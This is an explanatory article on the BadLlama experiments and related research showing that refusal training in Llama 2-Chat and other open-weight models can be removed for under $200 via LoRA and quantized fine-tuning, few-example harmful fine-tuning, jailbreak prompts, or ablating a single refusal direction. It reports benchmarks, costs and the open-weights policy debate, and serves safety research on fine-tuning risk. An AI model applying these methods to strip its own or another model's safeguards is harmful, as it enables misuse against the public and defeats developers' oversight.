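# BadLlama: the cheap removal of safety training from open-weight language models

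## Open weights and how Llama 2 was trained to refuse

BadLlama is the name a small group of AI safety researchers gave in 2023 to their altered versions of Llama 2-Chat, a family of conversational language models that Meta had released for anyone to download. Meta had trained these models to refuse harmful requests. In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) reported undoing that training in the 13-billion-parameter version for less than $200. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) did the same to the largest version on a similar budget, and concluded that safety training does not effectively prevent misuse once a model's weights are public.

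### Weights, base models and chat models

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a comparatively short program that does arithmetic with them. The program converts text into numbers, passes them through many layers of weights, and calculates a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. It produces a reply by repeating this process, adding one token each time. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own hardware and change any of the numbers.

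The weights get their values in stages. In pre-training, the developer adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting the next token in a huge body of text. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that pre-training used 2 trillion tokens of publicly available text, and that the 70-billion-weight model alone took about 1.7 million hours on data-centre graphics chips (GPUs). The result is a base model, which continues text. Pre-training does not teach it to follow or refuse instructions.

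Meta excluded some sites that held a lot of personal information but otherwise left the pre-training text unfiltered, including toxic material. An automatic classifier rated about 0.2% of the documents as more likely toxic than not. Touvron and colleagues said they did this mainly because a model that has seen hate speech is more useful for detecting it and needs fewer examples later to learn safe behaviour. They added that developers should deploy the base models only after significant safety tuning. Meta therefore relied on later training, and hardly at all on the selection of text, to keep the models from producing harmful answers.

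That later training is called fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a smaller, tailored dataset (Stanford HAI, 2024). Meta's researchers first fine-tuned Llama 2 on 27,540 prompts paired with good answers. They then collected more than 1.4 million human judgements about which of two answers was better, and trained the model towards the kind of answer people preferred. The result was Llama 2-Chat, which follows instructions and holds a conversation.

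Meta released both base and chat models, in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. It held back a 34-billion version because it lacked time to test it. Anyone who wanted a Llama 2 without refusal training could use the base model, but it lacked the chat model's ability to follow instructions. BadLlama examines whether the refusals can be removed from the chat model without losing that ability.

### Meta's three steps of safety fine-tuning

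Safety fine-tuning ran alongside the general fine-tuning and used the same methods, starting with supervised examples. Annotators wrote prompts that they thought might draw an unsafe response, in three broad areas: illicit and criminal activity, hateful and harmful activity, and unqualified advice, for instance on medicine or law. They then wrote the answer that the model should give. Meta instructed them to address any immediate safety concern, explain the risks, and offer further information where possible. After a few thousand such examples, the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's, and Touvron and colleagues moved on to reinforcement learning.

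In this second step annotators again wrote prompts meant to elicit unsafe behaviour, but now they compared several of the model's own answers and picked the safest. From these choices Meta trained a safety reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. The training minimises a quantity called the loss:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here x is the prompt, y₁ the answer that the annotator preferred, y₂ the one that the annotator rejected, r the score, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the two answers get equal scores, the loss is about 0.69. If the preferred answer leads by 2 points the loss falls to about 0.13, and if it trails by 2 points the loss rises to about 2.13. Pushing the loss down over many comparisons therefore gives a network that ranks answers roughly as the annotators would. (Meta also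 added a margin, so that clear-cut preferences produced larger gaps in score.)

The reward model then scores answers in place of the annotators, and Meta used these scores in two ways. In rejection sampling, the chat model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developers fine-tune the chat model on the highest-scoring answers. In proximal policy optimization, the chat model writes one answer at a time, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Meta used separate reward models for safety and helpfulness because the two goals can conflict. A complete answer to a dangerous question is helpful but unsafe, and a single score would not show both.

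The third step, context distillation, relies on the fact that a chat model tends to answer more safely when an instruction to be safe and responsible precedes the user's prompt. Meta's researchers put such an instruction before adversarial prompts, collected the safer answers, and fine-tuned the model to give those answers without the instruction, which built the instruction's effect into the weights. The method made answers vaguer on prompts that the model already handled well, so Meta kept a distilled answer only where the safety reward model scored it above the original.

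By Meta's own measurements, these methods worked. When Meta increased the safety data from none to about 100,000 samples and kept the helpfulness data at about 900,000, safety scores improved markedly and average helpfulness scores stayed level. The model wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, but a far larger share of a special set of 210 harmless prompts that looked dangerous. More than 350 people took part in red teaming, which means deliberately trying to provoke bad output. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the number of successful provocations per person per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds.

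These tests assume an adversary who types prompts but does not change the weights. As Lermen and colleagues pointed out, the Llama 2 paper describes safety training and red teaming in detail but does not discuss subversive fine-tuning, their term for further training meant to undo the safety training. The omission would be fairly minor for a company that kept its weights private, but Meta was about to publish Llama 2's weights.

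### A served model and a downloaded one

Most people use language models through a company's website or API. The weights stay on the company's machines, so the company can add safeguards around the model. It can filter incoming prompts and outgoing answers, keep logs, close the accounts of people who abuse the service, and quickly replace the model if someone discovers a way past its refusals. Refusal training is then one of several safeguards, and the company may still be able to prevent or limit misuse if it fails.

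When the weights are downloaded, the person who runs the model decides whether to use these layers. Meta published sample code for safety checks on inputs and outputs and a guide to responsible use, and its licence and acceptable use policy forbid unlawful uses. A business that builds a customer-service bot has good reason to adopt the checks, but someone who wants harmful output will leave them out, and a licence gives only legal protection. The only technical barrier left against that person is the training inside the weights, and that person can edit the weights. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* describes refusal training as typical of open-weight models, so the problem is not limited to Llama 2.

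Keeping the weights private does not by itself protect a model's refusals, because developers increasingly let customers fine-tune models that stay on the developer's servers. Stanford HAI reports that a very small and cheap fine-tuning run made ChatGPT-3.5, one such model, respond to most harmful prompts. A company that hosts the fine-tuning can still inspect the customer's training data and shut down the resulting model. Lermen and colleagues stress that a developer cannot recall weights once they are published.

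### LoRA and quantization

Full fine-tuning of a model with 70 billion weights takes close to a data centre's worth of hardware, so the freedom to edit those weights would mean little without a less demanding method. The computer has to hold the weights and, for each weight it trains, several more numbers that record how to adjust it. Two techniques reduced the hardware needed, and developers had already adopted both for ordinary purposes unrelated to safety.

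The first is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed at Microsoft. A model's weights sit in large rectangular tables, or matrices. At each one the model takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by the matrix W, and passes on the result, h = Wx. LoRA leaves W frozen and adds a correction:

h = Wx + BAx

Training changes only A and B. A compresses the long list x into a few numbers, and B expands them back to full length. The rank is how many numbers A produces. B starts as all zeros, so the correction is zero at first and the model behaves exactly as before.

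Suppose W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, so it holds 8,192 × 8,192 = 67,108,864 numbers. An adapter of rank 8 consists of an 8 × 8,192 matrix A and an 8,192 × 8 matrix B. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the adapter's size as the rank times the number of inputs plus the number of outputs, here 8 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 131,072 numbers, or about 0.2% of the size of W. The rank of 8 is only an illustration, because Lermen and colleagues did not publish their exact methods.

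Hu and colleagues expected a low-rank correction to be enough because they hypothesized that adapting a pre-trained model to a new task changes it along only a few independent directions, however large the matrices are. Their experiments supported this. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, a rank of one or two could suffice where the full matrices had a rank of 12,288. In one configuration the saved file shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and the memory needed for training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The results matched or beat full fine-tuning on the tasks they tried. Users can add the product BA into W permanently, which yields an ordinary model of the same size and speed, or keep the adapter as a separate small file. Lermen and colleagues compare such files to software plug-ins, since people can download them and attach them to a model they already have.

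LoRA still requires the frozen weights to be held in memory. Quantization shrinks them by storing each weight with fewer bits, and so less precisely. In a simple 8-bit scheme, the program finds the largest absolute value in a block of weights, rescales the block so that this value becomes 127, and rounds every weight to a whole number. If the largest weight is 0.5, a weight of 0.1 becomes 25.4 and is stored as 25. Converted back, it becomes about 0.098. The blocks are kept small so that an unusually large weight reduces the precision of only the few weights that share its block.

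The 70 billion weights of Llama 2's largest model take up about 140 gigabytes at the more usual 16 bits each, 70 gigabytes at 8 bits, and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. An adapter with 0.2% as many numbers, kept at 16 bits, would add less than a third of a gigabyte. Training also needs some working memory. Lermen and colleagues put the memory requirement at around 70 to 80 gigabytes at 8 bits and at least 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, which a single data-centre GPU can hold.

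In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) combined frozen weights rounded to 4 bits with 16-bit adapters and found no loss of performance against full 16-bit fine-tuning in their tests. This cut the memory needed to fine-tune a model with 65 billion weights from more than 780 gigabytes to less than 48. They published the method in May 2023, along with free software, a few months before the BadLlama experiments. The combination is still a standard tool. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) uses it to teach a language model to annotate proteins, and credits it with making it possible to fine-tune multi-billion-parameter models on one commodity GPU.

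### From the LLaMA leak to the BadLlama project

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, the predecessor to Llama 2, to researchers who applied for access. Meta's team hoped that sharing the models would speed up research and help with known problems such as toxicity and bias (*LLaMA*, 2023). Someone soon put the full set of weights on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could download them.

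On 6 June two US senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), published by Hawley's office, reproduces the letter. The senators acknowledged that open models help outsiders find and fix flaws, and that concentrating the technology in a few firms has its own dangers. But they argued that companies can update and control centralized models more effectively when abuse occurs, and they accused Meta of releasing LLaMA with "seemingly minimal" protections and no meaningful assessment of the risk. Their questions included how Meta had vetted the researchers, what it had done in training to prevent abuse, and whether it had considered offering access through an interface instead. They also complained that LLaMA would write a scam message that ChatGPT refused to write,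 which is to be expected because LLaMA was a base model that had not been trained to refuse requests.

Llama 2 came out that same summer. Its chat version had extensive safety training, which addressed part of the criticism. But Meta loosened access, replacing the application process for researchers with a public release for research and commercial use. Touvron and colleagues defended this by arguing that openness lets more people examine the models and improve their safety, spreads expertise beyond a few large companies, and spares others the expense of pre-training. They acknowledged that not everyone who uses such models means well.

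Jeffrey Ladish described how the project began in an interview with Filan, *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*. Ladish directs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the offensive cyber capabilities of AI and how far people can control the most advanced models. He had earlier helped build the information security programme at the AI company Anthropic. In the summer of 2023 he was a mentor in SERI MATS, a fellowship that pairs junior AI safety researchers with senior ones. Two of his scholars were Pranav Gade, then affiliated with the AI company Conjecture and the Indian institute IIIT Lucknow, and Simon Lermen. Charlie Rogers-Smith, Palisade Research's chief of staff, was also an author of both papers. The group had planned to work on Alpaca, a version of the first LLaMA that a Stanford team had fine-tuned to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. A few weeks in, Meta released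 Llama 2, which was much more thoroughly trained, and the group switched to it.

In *unRLHF*, a post about the project that October, Gade, Ladish and Lermen (2023) presented the results as a case against releasing model weights. Ladish told Filan that he had been fairly sure beforehand that the refusals could be removed, but had not known whether it would be expensive. He mainly wanted to establish the point in public, since as far as he knew nobody had tested it.

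## What the 2023 experiments did and found

The group's first attempt, before Llama 2 came out, used a different method from the one that eventually worked. Gade tried to train Alpaca to behave like a base model again, since base models do not refuse requests. Gade and colleagues report in *unRLHF* that training the 7-billion-weight version cost only about $50, but the outcome depended heavily on the training settings and the model often repeated itself. Like any base model, it also needed requests phrased as the opening of a document.

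The group had not expected Meta to publish the Llama 2 base models too, and their release removed the reason for this approach. Gade started from Llama 2-Chat and trained it to stop refusing but keep following instructions. In a reply to readers, he conceded that training an unrestricted model from a base model is unsurprising. But after a handful of conversations with such a model, he found it less helpful than his own. The BadLlama paper tests that impression by comparing BadLlama with Llama 2-Chat and with a public unrestricted model that other developers had trained from the Llama 2 base model.

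### BadLlama on AdvBench

Gade and colleagues first measured refusals on AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), a paper on automatically generated jailbreaks. A typical instruction is to write a program that exploits a software flaw. The jailbreak paper describes 500 instructions, but Gade and colleagues counted 520 in their version.

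The researchers gave all 520 AdvBench prompts to three models of 13 billion weights and searched the answers for common refusal phrases, such as "I am sorry" and "I cannot". They counted any answer without such a phrase as compliance, even if it was useless. AdvBench's stated standard is stricter, since it requires a reasonable attempt at the task. But according to *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024), a follow-up from Palisade Research on Meta's next generation of models, AdvBench's developers also scored answers by matching text in practice.

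The table gives the share of requests that each model refused. With more than one try, a request counts as refused only if the model refuses every time.

| Model (13 billion weights) | One try | Two tries | Three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat | 99.03% | 98.84% | 98.65% |
| Public unrestricted model | 13.26% | 5.00% | 2.11% |
| BadLlama | 2.11% | 0.38% | 0% |

On the first try, Llama 2-Chat refused 515 requests, the public unrestricted model refused 69, and BadLlama refused 11. A language model picks its tokens partly at random, so repeating a request can produce a different answer. Two further tries reduced Llama 2-Chat's refusals by only two, so Meta's training held up well against a persistent user, but it failed almost completely against someone who could change the weights.

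The figures for the public model also show that certain requests set off refusals fairly consistently. If it had refused every request with the same probability of 13.26%, it would have refused both times in about 1.8% of cases (0.1326 × 0.1326), but the actual figure was 5%. BadLlama had the same tendency on a smaller scale, but it had answered everything by the third try, and someone who runs a model on their own machine can repeat a request as often as they like.

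### RefusalBench and the human raters

Gade and colleagues put little weight on these AdvBench results, which is why they scored them roughly. They found that 24 of the benchmark's instructions were slight variations on a request for help making a bomb. Lermen and colleagues, who used the same set, found a further 19 that mentioned insider trading and 17 that mentioned government databases, so these three topics make up more than a tenth of the benchmark. Both groups also criticized AdvBench for leaving out many of the large-scale harms that worried them most, such as biological weapons.

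The group therefore built its own benchmark, RefusalBench, with 783 requests in seven categories: hate speech (143), harassment, illegal activities, homicide and misinformation (110 each), and hacking and weapons (100 each). They wrote seed requests by hand and had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, write about ten similar requests for each. The 783 requests came from perhaps 70 or 80 originals, so the set is less varied than its size suggests. On the subject of bombs, at least, it is less repetitive than AdvBench, since only 7 of its requests contain the word "bomb".

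BadLlama had three hired contractors read the answers of all three models and judge whether each was a refusal. The contractors saw the answers in shuffled order and did not know which model had written each one. They disagreed in 3% of cases, which the researchers settled themselves.

Llama 2-Chat refused almost everything in every category. The public unrestricted model followed 60 to 80% of the instructions, depending on the category. BadLlama followed 99.5% in most categories, but 90% for hate speech. In most categories, the raters disagreed more often than BadLlama refused, so the last decimal may depend on how disputed cases were resolved, but the gaps between the three models are far too wide for this to affect the comparison.

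Hate speech is the largest category, with 143 requests. BadLlama complied with 90% of them and refused about 14. Gade and colleagues do not discuss why it refused these. The cause is unlikely to be a general feature of Llama 2, because the 70-billion-weight model in the second paper did not show the same pattern. The training data may explain the difference, since Volkov describes the second project's data as higher in quality.

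A model can also avoid a request without refusing it by answering a slightly different, more innocent question, which Gade and colleagues call a deflection. To catch deflections, they had one evaluator rate every answer as completely unhelpful (0), moderately helpful (0.5) or very helpful (1), with refusals scored as 0. Llama 2-Chat scored at the bottom of the scale. The public unrestricted model was rated moderately helpful, and BadLlama scored higher in every category, between moderately and very helpful. A contractor also ranked the three models' answers to each request and preferred BadLlama's in every category except hate speech.

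These ratings support Gade's view that the chat model was the better starting point, although very few people gave them, and the two models also differed in their training data. The ratings also explain an apparent conflict with the group's earlier figures, which used a different definition of success. *unRLHF* reported that BadLlama succeeded about 90% of the time and the public model about 64%. Those figures counted helpful answers, whereas the paper's 99.5% counts all answers that were not refusals.

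### What BadLlama kept, and what it cost

A model that answers every request is of little use if the extra training has damaged it. Gade and colleagues compared BadLlama with Llama 2-Chat on eight standard tests of general ability. BadLlama did slightly worse on most and slightly better on one, OpenBookQA, which tests elementary science. They describe the two models' performance as broadly similar.

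The BadLlama paper compared the cost of removing the safety training with the cost of pre-training the model. Meta had used 368,640 GPU-hours to pre-train the 13-billion-weight Llama 2, which comes to $552,960 at a rental price of $1.50 per GPU-hour. At the same price, BadLlama cost less than $200, so pre-training was at least 2,700 times as expensive. The $200 figure is based on a market price for computing time, but the group used a cluster that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, provides to researchers. The figure does not include the engineers' time or the payments to raters.

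Gade regarded this price as the main finding. Like Ladish, he had expected the method to work but had not known the cost. He hoped a concrete figure would give Meta and others a baseline for their decisions.

### LoRA and the 70-billion-weight model

Llama 2's largest version, with 70 billion weights, mattered more than the 13-billion-weight model. It was the most capable open-weight model at its release, and in October 2023 the top ten models on a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, were all derived from it. Ladish told Filan that after the first result on the 13-billion-weight model, the group turned to LoRA, found that it also worked, and then scaled it up to 70 billion weights.

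Lermen and colleagues applied LoRA, with the frozen weights quantized, to the chat models of all three sizes. Fine-tuning each model cost less than $200 and needed one GPU. The revised paper of May 2024 adds Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral AI, so the result is not specific to Meta's training. They also presented the work at a workshop on secure and trustworthy language models at ICLR 2024, a major machine-learning conference.

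On AdvBench, the altered 70-billion-weight model refused 5 of 520 requests, or just under 1%, while Llama 2-Chat refused nearly all of them. On RefusalBench, according to the revised paper, the altered model refused 5 of 783 requests and Llama 2-Chat refused 744. The remaining refusals followed no clear pattern. In the first version of the paper, no category had more than two refusals.

The model again kept its general ability, as measured by two tests. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level, and HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday description. The share of correct answers went from 0.62 to 0.63 on MMLU and from 0.82 to 0.83 on HellaSwag. These differences are too small to suggest that the model improved, but the scores rule out serious damage to the skills that the tests measure.

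Lermen and colleagues also checked whether fine-tuning was worth the effort when any user can try a jailbreak prompt. They repeated the AdvBench test with a simple jailbreak. Llama 2-Chat's refusal rate fell to between 30 and 50%, and the fine-tuned models' rate fell to zero. On this benchmark, the prompt alone was therefore at least half as effective as fine-tuning, which suggests the refusals were weak even against users who could not change the weights.

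Automatically generated jailbreaks of the kind AdvBench was built for did less well in a small trial. Lermen and colleagues tried five of these strings of odd-looking text, each added to a prompt, on two models. The strings often failed, and those that worked on one model did not reliably work on the other. Sometimes a model referred to a "team" or drew up a table because the string contained similar words. Lermen and colleagues called these results preliminary and pointed out that a company that hosts its model can filter such prompts.

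### Where the accounts disagree

The figures for RefusalBench changed between versions of the paper. Lermen's announcement of the results on an AI safety forum in October 2023 and the first version of the paper both list 618 refusals for Llama 2-Chat (78.9%) and 3 for the altered model (0.4%). The revised paper lists 744 (95.0%) and 5 (0.6%).

Most of the change in the first figure probably comes from how refusals were counted. Lermen and colleagues originally detected refusals by searching for eleven phrases, so they missed any refusal worded differently. A person then read all 783 answers from the altered model and raised its count from 3 to 4. Lermen and colleagues describe no such reading for Llama 2-Chat, so its original figure was probably too low. Blinded raters in the BadLlama paper found that the 13-billion-weight Llama 2-Chat refused almost every request in the same benchmark, which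 supports this. The search may also have missed some of the listed phrases. Lermen and colleagues say they searched lower-case text, but four of the eleven phrases contain capital letters. If the program converted only the answers to lower case, it could not have found those four.

If 744 is the better count, the original search missed about one refusal in six. That error weakened the paper's own case, because it made Llama 2-Chat look less safe before fine-tuning and the effect of fine-tuning look smaller. It is not clear why the altered model's count rose from 4 to 5, though the change makes no practical difference. The extra refusal could have come from a new reading of the same answers, from new answers, or from a newly trained copy of the model.

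The accounts of how the group made BadLlama are hard to reconcile. Gade and colleagues say they stayed under $200 "even without any Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning techniques", a family of methods that includes LoRA. Volkov, writing at the same organisation, says the same paper used 8-bit quantized LoRA over tens of hours, citing private communication for the time. Gade and colleagues kept their statement in the last revision of their paper, on 28 May 2024, about a month before Volkov's paper appeared.

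Several things favour the original account. Ladish recalls that the group began using LoRA after the 13-billion-weight result. Lermen's announcement listed five altered models, two made without LoRA (7 and 13 billion weights) and three made with it (7, 13 and 70 billion). Since two of these had 13 billion weights, Volkov may have had the other one in mind. The price is also plausible for full fine-tuning. At $1.50 per GPU-hour, $200 buys about 133 GPU-hours, enough to run an eight-GPU machine for more than 16 hours. None of this proves that Volkov was mistaken, and the question stays open without the group's training records. The answer affects how impressive the first result was as engineering, but not the finding for the 70-billion-weight model, where all accounts agree that the group used LoRA.

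### What the authors withheld

Outsiders cannot settle such questions because the group deliberately published very little about its methods. Lermen and colleagues distinguish the risk that someone misuses their models directly from the risk that someone reproduces their work and misuses the resulting models.

To prevent direct misuse, the researchers gave the weights to nobody outside their group and took standard security precautions. They also argued that a leak would add little, because other developers had already published versions of Llama 2 trained to help with any task, including malicious ones. Most of those developers had fine-tuned the base model on instructions and answers that included no refusals. Such models refused slightly more often than the group's own, but still gave harmful answers to the large majority of requests. This is an argument from marginal risk, the risk that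 a release adds to what people can already do. Critics of the BadLlama papers can use the same reasoning to argue that removing Llama 2-Chat's refusals gave the public little that it did not already have.

Lermen and colleagues withheld the training data and exact methods to make copying harder. They believed that the basic idea, cost and results were enough to make the point convincingly, and accepted that publishing these might inspire others to try. Gade and colleagues made the same choices for BadLlama. Both papers do print some harmful answers as illustrations, and Lermen and colleagues offered to share RefusalBench on request.

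Because of this secrecy, nobody could rerun the experiments exactly. The secrecy also lost much of its purpose within months, as at least three papers with similar findings appeared around October 2023. The following spring, Ladish told Filan that the vagueness had been "a little intentional at the time" but that he now felt relaxed about it, since many others had shown ways to do the same thing.

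### The argument from the experiments to a conclusion about release

Neither paper sets out its argument about releasing weights in numbered steps, but it depends on six premises.

1. Safety training hides a model's harmful abilities without removing them. Gade and colleagues infer this from jailbreaks: if a change of prompt is enough to get a forbidden answer, the ability to give it must still be in the weights. Ladish added in his interview with Filan that he was confident an altered model would answer questions on dangerous subjects that its new training data had never mentioned. It could hardly have learned those answers from the fine-tuning.

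2. Anyone who has the weights can undo the training cheaply. The two papers test this premise most directly, and their evidence for it is the budget of less than $200 per model.

3. The model's general abilities survive the process. The evidence is the set of standard tests, on which the altered models scored about as well as the originals.

4. The abilities that this sets free do serious harm, or will in later models. Neither experiment tested this. Gade and colleagues expected people to misuse Llama 2 mainly for deception, harassment, persuasion and disinformation, and said that they did not know how much harm it could cause. Ladish was blunter in the interview, where he called the model happy to answer anything but "not that smart", and so of limited help for many purposes. The authors were more worried about future models. Lermen and colleagues thought that models able to help build biological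 weapons, break into critical infrastructure or copy themselves without human help might arrive within a few years. Both papers cite Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who told a US Senate committee in July 2023 that there was a substantial risk of AI systems supplying the missing steps in bioweapons production within two to three years.

5. No known technique prevents this. Lermen and colleagues knew of no way to provably remove unsafe abilities from a language model without compromising the model itself. They considered leaving harmful text out of the training data, but objected that the same knowledge of biology or computer security can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. They also mentioned "self-destructing" models, which other researchers had designed to resist retraining for harmful tasks, and noted that the only experiment had used an older type of model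 that does not generate text as Llama does. In his forum post Lermen added that a safe open-weight model would have to withstand every method that anyone might invent after its release.

6. Once a developer has released the weights, it can neither control their use nor recall them, whereas it can withdraw a hosted model.

Both papers conclude from these premises that developers should assess the risks from fine-tuning before deciding whether to release a model's weights. Gade and colleagues wanted that assessment to cover more than the removal of refusals. A malicious user could also fine-tune a model for a harmful task, such as deceiving people, and they expected that this could make it significantly better at the task, although they had not tried this. Lermen and colleagues also asked developers to weigh the benefits of release. They cited the saving in pre-training costs that Meta had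 mentioned and kinds of safety research that need access to the weights.

Lermen went much further in the forum post, urging Meta to reconsider its policy of publishing powerful models. He wrote that "if you can't limit the behavior, you need to limit the distribution," and that future releases would do more harm than good despite their significant benefits.

If the first three premises hold, a developer that tests only the model with its refusals intact has not measured what a person who downloads it can do. That is enough reason to test the altered model as well, even if the test then finds little danger. The case for limiting distribution also depends on whether the fourth premise holds and whether the harm outweighs what people gain from open models, and the 2023 experiments measured neither.

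## Why a little training undoes refusals

The BadLlama papers start from the premise, inferred from jailbreaks, that safety training only hides harmful abilities. Gade and colleagues also hypothesized that safety fine-tuning is reversible, and that further fine-tuning would remove safeguards at least as well as it adds them. Their experiments confirmed the prediction but did not explain it. Lermen conceded in October 2023 that the group did not understand how LoRA had undone the safety training, and suggested that it might simply have deactivated the circuits responsible for refusals.

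Another possible explanation is that the model gives harmful answers because it has just learned them in training. Lermen and colleagues had some evidence against this from 103 extra requests about copyright, which their training data did not cover. With these included, the altered 70-billion-weight model refused 1.9% of 886 requests, or about 17. Five of those refusals were in the seven main categories, so the model refused about 12 of the copyright requests and complied with nearly nine in ten. But copyright infringement takes little special knowledge, so the test has little bearing on dangerous subjects.

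### A hundred examples, or ten

Two other groups published similar experiments in the same month, using so little training data that it could hardly have taught the models much. In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight chat models from five organisations, including Llama 2-Chat at 7 and 13 billion weights, on 100 harmful questions and answers. They then asked the original and fine-tuned models 200 questions about illegal activity, hate speech and malware, topics they had kept out of the training set. The original models gave improper answers to between 0 and 25.5% of these questions, and the fine-tuned models to between 98 and 99.5%. For the 13-billion-weight Llama 2-Chat, 50 training examples were enough to raise the rate of improper answers to 93%.

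The training also changed the model's behavior in settings it had not covered. All 100 examples were single exchanges in English, yet the altered Llama 2 gave improper answers to 98.5% of the questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French, up from just under 20% in each. When two annotators continued 30 conversations past the first answer, the second answer was still unsafe in 28. The model's average score on six tests of general ability fell only from 55.8 to 55.1. A hundred English examples on other topics cannot have taught the model to discuss malware in Chinese, so it must already have had the language and the knowledge.

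In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on as few as ten examples. They used the 7-billion-weight Llama 2-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights are private but which can be trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They then wrote 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, based on the uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers rated 5 before and after fine-tuning. The starting rates vary because the researchers matched the model's standing instructions to each dataset.

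| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2-Chat 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples stressing obedience, none harmful (highest rate reached) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca (everyday instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (everyday instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

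After training on ten harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with almost all harmful requests, while Llama 2-Chat complied with only 50%. A gap remained at 100 examples, so the common claim that both models broke equally easily is only roughly true. Still, both lost most of their refusals after training on a dataset thousands of times smaller than the one used to teach them to refuse. Qi and colleagues concluded that current methods of safety training make "relatively surface-level changes to the model".

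The third row of the table is the most directly relevant to the premise, because its ten examples contained nothing harmful and only trained the model to put obedience first. The model could not have learned harmful answers from them. The researchers also checked that the wording of their test had not caused the result. With the same standing instruction but no fine-tuning, neither model gave any answers that received the top rating.

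### Refusals that wear away by accident

The last two rows show the effect of fine-tuning without harmful intent. Alpaca and Dolly are widely used datasets of ordinary instructions with helpful answers, the sort of data a business might use to adapt a chat model to its needs. One pass of training on either dataset weakened both models' refusals, though far less than deliberate attacks did. Training on a third dataset, which teaches a model to discuss images, raised Llama 2-Chat's rate from 0 to 18.8%.

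Qi and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Neural networks tend to lose old behaviour when new training does not rehearse it, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Training that rewards only helpfulness may also upset the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. After fine-tuning, requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently got through more often than others, perhaps because Meta and OpenAI had collected less safety data on those subjects, or because the pre-training text covered them differently.

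Some supposedly harmless datasets also contain harmful material that nobody noticed. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) found that retraining models that take images as well as text on a cleaned dataset only partly restored their safety, so contamination explains only some of the loss. Before the cleaning, models trained with LoRA were less safe than models trained in full on the same data, but afterwards the two were about equally safe. LoRA apparently picks up a small number of harmful examples more readily than full training does, even though it trains far fewer weights.

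Safety training probably leaves harmful abilities in place and only makes the model unlikely to use them. This would explain why fine-tuning on everyday instructions can erode refusals by accident. If Llama 2-Chat had lost the ability to write a fraudulent letter, training on those instructions should not have brought it back.

### One direction among thousands

Fine-tuning adds something to a model, so fine-tuning experiments can't fully rule out that the new training supplied the new answers. Experiments that only remove something avoid this problem. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran such an experiment on 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights, including all three sizes of Llama 2-Chat.

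As text passes through a model, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. The list can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. Many researchers believe that models represent concepts as directions in this space, so that the further an arrow extends in a certain direction, the more it represents some quality, such as positive sentiment. Arditi and colleagues found such a direction for refusal in each model.

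Let r be an arrow of length 1 that points in the refusal direction. Any activation x then splits into two parts:

x = (r · x) r + x⊥

The product r · x multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results. It measures how far x points along r. The first part of x lies along the refusal direction, and the second, x⊥, is the remainder, which is at right angles to that direction.

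In two dimensions, take r = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 0). Then r · x = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3. The part of x along r is 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4), and the part perpendicular to r is (3.2, −2.4). Changing the 3 to 0 or 10 would leave the perpendicular part the same. In a model whose activations have 8,192 entries, the refusal direction takes up one dimension and leaves 8,191 for everything else, such as the subject of the request, the language and the facts needed for an answer.

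The researchers gave each model 100 harmful requests, nearly all of which it normally refused. When they removed the part of the activations that lies along the refusal direction, the models refused far less often and gave unsafe answers, according to both a search for refusal phrases and a separate classifier. When they strengthened that part on 100 harmless requests, the models began to refuse those too. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

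This is better evidence for the premise than any of the fine-tuning results. The intervention used no examples of harmful answers and taught the model nothing, so whatever the model wrote afterwards came from what it already contained. The result also helps explain why a small LoRA adapter can be enough to remove refusals. Arditi and colleagues showed that a rank-one change to the weights has the same effect as the intervention, and one is the lowest rank a LoRA adapter can have. So a change that small can remove refusals, though this doesn't prove that fine-tuning works the same way.

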